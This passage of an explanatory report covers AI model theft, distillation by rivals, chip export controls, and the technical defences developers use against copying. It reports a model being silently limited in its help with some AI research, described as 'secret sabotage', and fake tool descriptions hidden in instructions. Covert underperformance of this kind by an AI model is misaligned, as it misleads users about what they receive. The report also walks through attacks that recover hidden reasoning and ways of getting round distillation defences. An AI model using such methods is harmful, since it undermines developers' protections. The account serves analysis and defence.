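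Claims of more serious thefts remain unproven. In April 2025 Harris and his brother Jeremie told TIME they had heard from national security officials and data-centre operators that attackers had stolen intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre. They did not name the company or show publicly what it had lost, so it is unclear whether the attackers took weights. The brothers may be right, but their firm works on AI security for the government and so has an interest in the problem.

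None of these is a confirmed theft of a closed frontier model by a foreign state. That is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. A state that had stolen a model would have good reason to use it quietly, and outsiders might not recognise it.

### Linwei Ding and other departing employees

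In the best-documented AI theft, Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted in January 2026, took confidential information about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. According to prosecutors, he copied text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded hundreds of them to a personal account. He was involved with two Chinese start-ups at the time.

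Ding's method shows why controls designed for weights may miss the theft of ideas. A megabyte can hold hundreds of pages of text, so his files would have counted for almost nothing against a network limit meant to stop a terabyte. But the conviction does not show how much the material would have helped a Chinese company, which would still have needed a factory able to make the chips.

American companies make similar accusations against each other. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential information about its Grok model after accepting a job at OpenAI. xAI sued OpenAI the next month, and OpenAI denied wanting other laboratories' secrets. A rival can also hire someone who takes no files. Courts applying trade-secret law then have to separate the old employer's secrets from the employee's general skill.

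Intelligence services can recruit an employee with bribes or threats, or arrange for an agent to apply for a job. RAND cites an American defence study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 per cent of cases, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Encouraging staff to report concerns could therefore prevent some thefts, but in most of the cases studied nobody had noticed anything.

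### Are ideas easier to take than weights?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts about protecting "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. The experts rated recruitment, careless talk and other human weaknesses as practical ways for every kind of attacker, from amateurs to leading states, to obtain these insights. The table compares them with model weights.

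| | Weights | Algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Often a terabyte or more | From a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Location | Can be confined to a few servers | Code, documents, messages and people's memories |
| What the thief gains | One working model, immediately | Possible improvements to several generations of models |
| What the thief still needs | Enough chips to run it | Chips, data and engineers to train a model |

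A single idea is usually easier to take than a model's weights, and its value depends little on its size. The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, is simple enough to explain in a conversation. Google researchers published it in 2017. The same year, researchers published an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone who had obtained this method before publication would have had no model to run, but could have made every later model more useful.

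A laboratory's complete know-how is much harder to steal. It includes large training programs and the judgement of people who have run them. No single employee is likely to know it all, just as no engineer could explain the whole F-35. A thief might learn which technique a laboratory uses without learning how to make it work on different chips or what to do when a training run fails. Here too, a strong laboratory could work out the missing steps faster than a weak one.

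One measure of what methods are worth is how much computing they save. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a study of language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods were eight months out of date would need twice as much computing as the leader for the same result, and one two years behind would need eight times as much. Stealing every improvement would remove that disadvantage, which would be especially valuable to a developer short of chips. Stealing a single secret would remove only part of it, and the thief would fall behind again as the leader made further improvements.

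A new idea can give a laboratory an advantage for anywhere from weeks to years. The advantage ends when something better replaces the idea or when competitors discover it independently, which is easier once a product shows that it works. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and hid its full reasoning traces. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later and published its own training method. Techniques that are hard to infer from a model's answers, such as a better way of selecting training data, may stay secret for longer.

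The main defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend is compartmentalisation, which means giving each employee only the information their work requires. Its milder forms are ordinary good practice. The strictest versions would put researchers in isolated, shielded rooms and restrict their travel and communication. This would probably disrupt daily work more than guarding weights does, because researchers exchange ideas constantly but rarely need to copy an entire model. Engineers who could not talk freely would also find it harder to pass on tacit knowledge to colleagues.

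## Can control of chips stop a copier?

Someone who has collected a model's answers, or stolen its weights, still needs chips to use them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of the best AI chips to China. How much this limits copying depends first on how much computing power a copier needs.

### How much computing copying takes

DeepSeek, unusually, has published how much computing it used for pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving users. The table gives these figures in hours of use of one Nvidia H800 chip, or chip-hours. American rules allowed China to buy the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections, until October 2023. The figures come from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the R1 paper by Guo and colleagues, and DeepSeek's March 2025 description of its servers.

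The fine-tuning row is an estimate that assumes one pass through 32 billion tokens at the same cost per token as V3's pretraining. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February accusation might have contained roughly that many tokens.

| Work | Chip-hours | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining V3 | 2,664,000 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on 32 billion tokens of answers | About 5,800 | 0.2% |
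| Reinforcement learning and related data for R1-Zero and R1 | 147,000 | 5.5% |
| Serving users for one day in early 2025 | 43,500 | 1.6% |
| Serving users for a year at that rate | 15.9 million | About 600% |

Fine-tuning on a large collection of answers therefore takes very little compute. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 could have done it in about three hours. But the answers don't replace pretraining. A copier without enough chips to pretrain a model can start from an open-weight one, as the Shanghai researchers who used o1's answers did.

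Distillation mainly saves the computing needed to produce training examples. At the speed of DeepSeek's servers, writing 32 billion tokens would take about 8,300 chip-hours, so a developer whose own model wrote equally good answers would save little by using someone else's. A weaker model has to make many attempts for each usable answer. If only one in 100 were good enough, producing the same amount of usable text would take about 830,000 chip-hours, nearly a third of the total for V3's pretraining. With distillation, the teacher's owner does that computing instead. The copier may also avoid some failed experiments, which the table leaves out.

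Reinforcement learning is harder to avoid because the student model has to generate its own attempts. The amount of computing it uses is also growing. DeepSeek wrote in December 2025 that training V3.2 after pretraining had used more than 10 per cent as much computing as pretraining itself.

Serving users takes the most computing power. In early 2025, DeepSeek's servers used as many chip-hours every two months as it had taken to pretrain its V3 model, and a more popular model would need more. Chip controls are therefore a serious obstacle for a company that wants to sell a copied model to millions of people, but they hardly affect an intelligence agency that has stolen a model for its own use. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of a single server with eight H200s, Nvidia's improved version of the H100, and one such server could be enough for a small team.

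### H200 sales to China

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, put this into effect through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now consider each licence application separately. Under the rule, a manufacturer may ship China and Macau no more than half as many of a given chip as it ships to US customers, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. In the bureau's announcement (2026), bureau head Jeffrey Kessler argued that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem".

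The department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD as of 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records that a congressional committee released in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). None had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China, though the January rule still allowed licensed sales.

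### The rule on remote access

A company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one. In October 2023 the Commerce Department prohibited exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the department did not specify whether this covered a data centre in a country such as Malaysia that kept the chips and sold their computing power to a Chinese customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. Tolomia (2026) reported that guidance in May 2026 confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also needed licences, but the guidance concerned sales of chips, not rentals.

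The department addressed renting in a rule issued on 16 November 2026 and effective three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to obtain a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese-headquartered company "a significant volume of computing power". The rule also covers services to companies from Macau and from other countries under American arms embargoes. If a data centre starts such a service after it has received the chips, its owner or operator must obtain the licence. Operators that already provided such a service have until 17 February 2027 to comply. Officials will judge applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. It exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts.

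The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The department considers the risk of diversion in these countries unusually high. American-owned companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

The limit on rented computing is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 15,832:

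12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of 750. That is less than 1 per cent of a 100,000-chip cluster, too few to train the largest models but enough for a good deal of smaller work. If 758 H100s ran as efficiently as DeepSeek's chips, they could repeat V3's pretraining in about five months or R1's reinforcement learning in eight days. They could not have served DeepSeek's users, who used an average of about 1,800 chips in early 2025.

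Linked data centres that share work count together towards the limit. A copier might try to stay below it by renting from several unconnected companies, much as distillers allegedly spread their requests over thousands of accounts. Suppliers are therefore expected to ask who a data centre's customers are and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the licence requirement also covers using remote computing to train models for the restricted companies or to supply them with models. But the same rule removed an earlier export control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. That control was part of a Biden-era rule that the government had never enforced.

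The limit looks strict compared with the department's approvals for direct sales. If all 880,000 approved chips were H200s, they would provide more than 1,000 times the computing power that a Chinese company may rent at one site without a licence.

### Can the department regulate renting?

Export law traditionally covers goods, software and technology sent abroad, and a customer who rents a chip receives none of these. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the bureau used to advise companies that providing computing power fell outside its rules, and that it had supported a bill to extend its authority. Yet the bureau now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited such services to Chinese companies. A data centre challenging the new rule in court could cite both the old advice and the bureau's support for the bill.

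That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would settle the matter by letting the Commerce Department require licences for remote access that poses a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law by late November.

Members of both parties also wanted to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. As of 23 November, a proposed Senate amendment would ban exports of some of the most powerful chips to countries including China, but the House had passed its version of the bill without a comparable provision (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Lawmakers were drawing on several other bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act would originally have given Congress 30 days' notice of certain licences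 so that it could block them. Lau and colleagues report that a revised version would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. The Chip Security Act would require security features in the chips. The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2026), opposes this requirement as untested and possibly unworkable.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The best evidence of smuggling comes from court cases, though most have not reached a verdict. According to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), the Commerce and Justice departments said in November 2026 that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. In at least one earlier case, the defendants pleaded guilty to smuggling offences: Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company did so in October 2025. The Justice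 Department said their scheme involved exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

Billions of dollars' worth of smuggled chips would help a copier a great deal. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $1 billion buys 25,000 chips. If assembled in one place, these could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pretraining in less than five days. Smugglers may instead sell them to many small buyers, who could fine-tune and run models but not pretrain a large one.

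Renting chips was easier than smuggling them and, before November, probably legal. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. The Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* cites a New York Times investigation, according to which another data centre, due to open in Malaysia in 2027, was expected to supply a large Chinese technology company. If these reports are right, the controls had made training more expensive and less convenient for China's richest companies but had not prevented it.

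### The Megaspeed allegations

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was one of Nvidia's major customers. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion of diverting chips and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation but had announced no charges when the two departments published this account in November 2026.

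On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. They now need licences for American technology, which officials will refuse by default, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, in a filing quoted by *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The department can make that judgement without proving that anyone diverted a chip.

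Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and said it complies with American and local law. One of the other companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. Alibaba called the listing a mistake and said Apex had never redirected restricted chips.

Alice Huang, who left Megaspeed in August 2025, has separately been accused of working with Chinese intelligence. The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that she did, but CNN found officials divided, and the attorney general said that investigators had not decided. UA.News' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* reports that Reuters could not verify the claim and that China called it groundless. Even if the allegation were true, it would not establish that Megaspeed's chips went to China.

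The case does show that enforcement can be slow. More than two years may have passed between the start of the investigation and the listing, and a cluster of AI chips can train several models in that time. The New York Times also reported that the Justice Department took over the case from Commerce agents after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

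### Making chips with older machines

Smuggling and renting would matter less if China could make equally good chips itself. The main difficulty is lithography, the use of light to print a circuit's pattern on silicon. The smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

size = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The value of k depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25. The older deep-ultraviolet machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and have a numerical aperture of up to 1.35, which gives a limit of about 36 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, and with a numerical aperture of 0.33 their limit is about 10 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never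 let it ship one to China.

Chinese firms have got further with the older machines than many people expected. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor made by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found that SMIC had used a seven-nanometre-class process (the label refers to a generation of chips, not a measurement). SMIC does this by splitting a fine pattern into several coarser ones and printing them in turn. Each extra step takes time and has to line up with the previous ones. If each of 30 extra steps ruined 1 per cent of the chips, only 74 per cent would survive.

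By late 2025 TechInsights had found a newer SMIC process in another Huawei phone. It judged the circuits less dense than those made with the five-nanometre processes TSMC and Samsung introduced around 2020. SMIC had therefore gone beyond copying a product and learned to improve a process itself, but it was still about five years behind and relied largely on imported machines. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a Chinese-made deep-ultraviolet machine.

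Production figures can exaggerate China's progress in AI chips. The state-run Global Times (2026) reported that SMIC's monthly capacity rose in a year from about 1.02 million to 1.12 million wafers (the discs that chips are printed on), but this covers every kind of chip, including simple ones for cars and appliances. Some Chinese AI chips have also contained foreign parts. TechInsights found processor pieces from TSMC in samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C. TSMC said that it had not supplied Huawei since 2020, and an intermediary appears to have ordered the pieces.

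### The extreme-ultraviolet prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. People familiar with the project said a team including former ASML engineers had built it by reverse engineering ASML's machines. China had recruited such engineers with signing bonuses of roughly $420,000 to $700,000, and some worked under false names. The team also bought second-hand parts from older machines, and about 100 recent graduates took components apart and reassembled them while cameras recorded each desk.

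The recruits brought tacit knowledge from ASML, and the recordings may have preserved some of what the graduates learned by practice.

The prototype generated EUV light, but according to Reuters it had not produced working chips. EUV light is difficult to make and to use. ASML's machines make it by hitting 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second with a laser. Air and glass absorb it, so it must travel through a vacuum and be directed by mirrors rather than lenses. The German company Zeiss makes ASML's mirrors, and says that if one were enlarged to the size of Germany, its highest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre. An engineer who knows ASML's light source may not know how Zeiss polishes a mirror. Reuters' sources said precise optics were the main thing the Chinese team lacked.

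The government reportedly wanted working chips from the machine by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML needed almost two decades to get from a working prototype in 2001 to chips in commercial products in 2019. If China reached the same point by 2030, it would have taken about five years, far less than the Gilli brothers' account of complex weapons would suggest. China would also have to make the machines reliable enough to run almost continuously. In the Global Times article from late November 2026, the Chinese telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang still called the most advanced lithography machines a bottleneck.

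### Do controls help or encourage copying?

Supporters of chip controls think the controls preserve an American lead and limit what companies can gain from distillation. They have a good argument, since the computing figures show that collected answers replace only a small part of the computing a company needs. Xiang also told the Global Times that the gap between the best Chinese and American models could last for quite some time, partly because large training clusters are so expensive.

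In July 2026, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the lead at six to nine months on average and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The article does not explain how he arrived at the second estimate, and Anthropic campaigns for tighter controls. His estimates also complicate the case for those controls. If he is right, distillation halved the lead while chip controls were in force, so a shortage of chips had not made distillation useless.

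Critics argue that the controls push Chinese companies towards what the United States wants to prevent. A company short of computing has more reason to get its answers from an American model, as the former Alibaba engineer told Reuters. If it can't buy Nvidia's chips, it also has more reason to buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei money and customers to help it improve. Ma Jihua, another Chinese analyst, told the Global Times that a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up this shift. The same article reports that Huawei's chips can already handle many tasks that involve running existing models. Training new models is harder. China had also been subsidising chipmaking for years before the 2022 controls, so some of this shift would have happened anyway.

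Both arguments could be correct, because controls could widen the gap for several years and later help to create a strong Chinese competitor. The February 2027 deadline for data centres allows an earlier test. If controls preserve the gap, the Chinese companies that relied most on rented chips should release weaker or later models than competitors with their own supply, even if they keep collecting answers from American models. If controls mainly change how companies work, those that lost rented chips should send more requests to American models and train more of their own models on Chinese chips, but their lag should change little.

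American developers are tightening their defences against distillation at the same time, which could also widen the gap. Chhabra said that Anthropic was closing accounts "on the order of millions" a week. A wider gap in 2027 would therefore be poor evidence that chip controls work, unless it was largest among the companies that had lost the most computing power. Evidence about domestic chips will take longer to appear, and the most informative would be a leading Chinese model pretrained entirely on chips made in Chinese factories, at a cost its developer could afford to repeat.

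## Can technical protection stop copying?

Military engineers can design a weapon so that an enemy who captures it learns as little as possible. AI developers can't protect a model from distillation in the same way, because the copier works from the model's answers and never takes the model apart. Developers can restrict who uses the model and what its answers contain, but the answers still have to be useful to paying customers.

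### How engineers protect weapons from a captor

The Pentagon adopted an anti-tamper policy in 1999. Its 2015 directive aims to prevent or delay an enemy's exploitation of critical technology, so delay alone counts as a success. The policy covers exported American weapons as well as those the United States keeps, and any of them may be lost in battle or stolen. Designers therefore have to assume that a hostile laboratory will one day have a complete weapon.

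Engineers first decide which parts would help an enemy most, since protecting everything would cost too much. These parts often include software, which can be stored in encrypted form and decrypted only inside a protected chip. If sensors detect someone drilling into the casing or changing the voltage, the chip erases its decryption key. The key may be only 256 bits long, so the chip can erase it in a fraction of a second, leaving gigabytes of data unreadable. Engineers also coat chips with materials that are hard to remove without destroying the circuit underneath.

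A patient captor may still defeat anti-tamper protection. Measuring how much electricity a chip uses can reveal its encryption key, and a laboratory with twenty captured examples can ruin several while it learns. Anti-tamper protection also cannot hide the shape of an aircraft or the alloy in a turbine blade, and it costs money. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that adding protection late in a weapon's development had raised costs and caused delays. It also found that managers disagreed about which technologies were critical.

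A simpler precaution is to leave secret technology out of weapons sold abroad. The Soviet Union exported T-72 tanks with weaker armour than its own T-72s had, and the United States has sold Abrams tanks without the depleted-uranium armour that its own army uses. Anyone who captures an exported tank can't study the better armour, but the ally who bought the tank is less well protected.

### The EP-3 incident

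On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3E, an aircraft that collects radio and radar signals, collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged American aircraft landed on the Chinese island of Hainan with 24 crew and a great deal of secret equipment on board.

The Intercept published the American damage assessment in 2017. The crew had thrown some material out of the aircraft and attacked equipment with an axe, but they had little preparation and left much of it intact enough for Chinese experts to examine. They had only minutes to do by hand what a protected chip does automatically. The investigators did not consider the losses catastrophic. Seymour Hersh gave a more alarming account in The New Yorker in 2010. He reported, based partly on unnamed former officials, that China had reverse-engineered the aircraft's operating system. Outsiders can't easily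 tell which account is closer to the truth.

### Malicious code in Ukrainian drones

Ukraine has reportedly tried a cheaper form of protection, which is to put malicious code on its drones. Forbes reported in April 2025 that the code could damage a USB port, stop Russian soldiers from reprogramming a captured drone, or let Ukrainians take over a reused drone or find its new operator. The article relied largely on a video from Russian social media, so it is uncertain how common such code is or how well it works.

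Once the code is written, adding it to another drone costs almost nothing, whereas protected chips could add a lot to the price of a cheap weapon. But the code probably hinders soldiers who want to reuse a drone more than engineers who want to understand it. Engineers can connect the drone to an isolated computer or read its memory chips directly. They can also copy the airframe and engine without running any of the software.

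### Checking who the customers are

A developer that sells access through an API can try to stop copiers from opening an account. It can ask for identity documents or company records, and compare them with the payment card and the location of the customer's computer. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. As a result, honest students and researchers may have to wait longer and hand over more personal information.

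These checks identify who opened an account, which is not always who uses it. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports Anthropic's claim that copiers work through networks controlling hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts, using false identities and stolen payment methods. A reseller could also be a real company with genuine documents, and the developer would never deal with the reseller's customers.

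### Detecting unusual use

Developers also check requests for signs of copying. Software called a classifier flags individual requests that look like attempts to collect training data. Other software looks for patterns shared across accounts, like those Anthropic found in the Chinese campaigns, and can detect copying even when each request looks harmless.

Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign began. OpenAI has acted against between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week over distillation, and the pace rose sharply in the summer of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Both companies share technical indicators with other developers. They have acted against many accounts, but these figures don't show how many they missed.

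Filters meant to stop copying also block some requests from honest customers. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic puts the false positive rate of its newest filter below 0.1 per cent. If the rate were exactly 0.1 per cent, one request in 1,000 were a real attempt at copying, and the filter caught every attempt, about half the requests it blocked would come from honest customers.

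Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts more expensive. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that an honest customer may therefore pay for a request that produced no answer. Anthropic also says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from copiers, so it loses revenue too.

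### Hiding a model's reasoning

Many developers show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning trace, or none of it. This denies copiers some of the most useful training material, while most customers still get the answer they wanted. But it also makes it harder for people who need to check how the model reached its answer or find out why it went wrong.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, reports a test of how much the full reasoning trace adds to distillation. Researchers trained copies of the same pretrained student model on different material. Some received what a customer normally sees, which is the teacher's final answers, summaries of its reasoning and its use of tools. Others also received the teacher's exact reasoning. This second group generally did better on cybersecurity tests, and further reinforcement learning did not remove their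 advantage. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes distillation less effective, but a student can still learn something from what remains visible. The study was internal, and cybersecurity may not be typical of other subjects.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* acknowledged in September 2026 that hidden reasoning could be recovered in some systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have since strengthened their protection.

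Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. Some of these methods restrict where the models' reasoning traces can be used. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* explains that API accounts created since 31 August can no longer edit parts of the earlier conversation with two of the newest models. Older models with weaker protection can't read the newer ones' traces, and only the organisation that made a request to Claude Sonnet 5.5 can use the resulting trace. Anthropic has also added a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that accounts that keep trying face lower usage limits, charges or a ban. Some developers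 had to change their software to keep working with Claude.

Nobody outside Anthropic has audited the result. The company counts reasoning tokens extracted on its own platform, so the figure leaves out anything copiers take elsewhere and any extraction that Anthropic fails to recognise. The figure also covers only reasoning, and a copier can still train on ordinary answers. Anthropic expects copiers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, and says it has not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the new defences.

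OpenAI tested its protection with automated attackers that adapted their requests as they went. The table gives the average share of attempts that recovered protected reasoning and the average number of attempts needed for one success. The second figure assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Reasoning that the attackers wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards | Average attempts per success |
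|---|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% | From about 2 to 500 |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% | From about 4 to 111 |

IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports that the results combine six attacking models. Between the two versions, OpenAI trained the new model to refuse such requests, added filters on inputs and outputs, and limited how customers can reuse protected reasoning. The test therefore can't show which change had the largest effect. A human team might also find an attack that the six models missed, although it would have to avoid being banned while it tried.

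### Altering the answers

A developer could instead give suspected copiers answers that make poor training data. The experiment in which Jiang removed a teacher's reasoning tested nine such defences in all. Jiang applied each one to the same 10,000 answers from Qwen3-14B, then trained a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct student on the result. Three defences reworded the answers to different degrees, three replaced 5, 15 or 30 per cent of them with plausible wrong ones, and the rest removed the reasoning or cut answers short.

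The table shows the strongest version of each defence. The last column shows how much the teacher's own scores fell on average when the defence was applied to its answers, which is a measure of what customers would lose.

| Defence | Student's mathematics | Student's programming | Student's conversation (out of 10) | Loss to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 0% |
| Heavy rewording | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
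| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |

Only removing the reasoning made a large difference, and only in mathematics. Most of the other differences could be due to chance. With 500 mathematics problems, the margin of error on a score near 68 per cent is about four points either way. Rewording was perhaps the worst choice, because it damaged some of the programs customers would have received and did not hinder the student.

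Even the one large effect may be overstated. Removing the reasoning cut the teacher's own mathematics score from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent. The teacher had already finished its answers, and deleting the working should not make a correct result wrong, so the procedure may have lost or garbled many of the results as well. If so, the student did badly partly because it learned from damaged answers, and both the benefit and the drawback of hiding reasoning would be smaller than the table suggests.

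The experiment used the simplest possible copier, who asked each question once and kept every answer. A more careful copier could test the programs, check the mathematics and discard the wrong answers. On the other hand, teacher and student came from the same family of models, which may have made copying easier. Jiang also gave the altered answers to everyone. A developer could give them only to suspected copiers, which would spare most customers, but the defence would then depend on how well the developer could detect copying.

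Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a subtler method. It changes the teacher's choice of words as it writes:

new score of token i = zᵢ + λ × dᵢ

Here z is the teacher's usual score, or logit, for a token, d estimates how much training on that token would harm a student, and λ controls the strength of the defence. To estimate d, the defender takes a small model as a stand-in for the student and shifts its weights slightly in a direction that makes it worse at the task. A token gets a higher d if the worse version favours it more than the original does. Suppose the teacher would normally choose among three tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the defence adds 1 to the score of the third, the probabilities become about 0.60, 0.17 and 0.23, so the teacher picks the harmful token more than twice as often.

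The method also makes the teacher's answers less accurate. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on school mathematics problems, the method reduced the student's accuracy by about 40 per cent when the teacher's fell by 20 per cent. Few customers would pay for a model that had lost a fifth of its accuracy.

Libon and colleagues then repeated the test with the original models and 5,231 problems, at five strengths of the defence that left the teacher solving at least 70 per cent. The altered answers often contained repetitive passages, and this time the copier deleted them before training. This raised the student's accuracy significantly above the original result. The copier needed no extra requests and no knowledge of the defence.

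Libon and colleagues argue that a defence has to be judged against a stated opponent, defined by how many requests it can make, how many different prompts it has, and what the API lets it see and control. An opponent with few good prompts but plenty of requests can repeat a prompt when the first answer is bad. Earlier tests missed this because they assumed one request per prompt. A developer who relied on those tests would have overestimated the protection, though the paper does not show that every such defence fails.

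Developers already use some alterations of this kind. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, which revealed that Anthropic silently added descriptions of fake tools to the model's instructions. A student model trained on the resulting records might learn to call the fake tools.

### Falling back to a weaker model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added a different defence. If its filters classed a request as attempted distillation, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry received the same treatment. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from Interconnects, quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no fallback.

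An honest customer who triggers the filter still gets a usable answer, which is better than a refusal. But a copier gets one too, and an Opus 4.8 answer may be worth having, since the strongest model's answers are not always the best training data. The copier also learns from the notice that the filter has recognised the request, and can change it and try again.

A hidden fallback would avoid that, but Anthropic's experience with another restriction suggests that customers would object. The company had also secretly limited how well Fable 5 could help with some AI research. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, according to the system card quoted by Willison (2026). Researchers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", and it dropped the policy within days (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). In an apology that Willison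 also quoted, Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them. Hidden ones had let it release the model sooner, but it now called them "the wrong tradeoff". Customers who unknowingly receive a deliberately weakened answer may rely on it instead of looking elsewhere, as they could after a refusal.

Copiers can also switch to other models. Anthropic says that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, tried to distil Fable 5's cybersecurity skills while developing its GLM-5.3 model. When the safeguards spoiled the results, Z.AI allegedly switched to an older Claude model and one from another developer. Z.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters. If the account is accurate, the safeguards protected Fable 5 but did not stop Z.AI from getting its data from other models.

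### Watermarks that survive training

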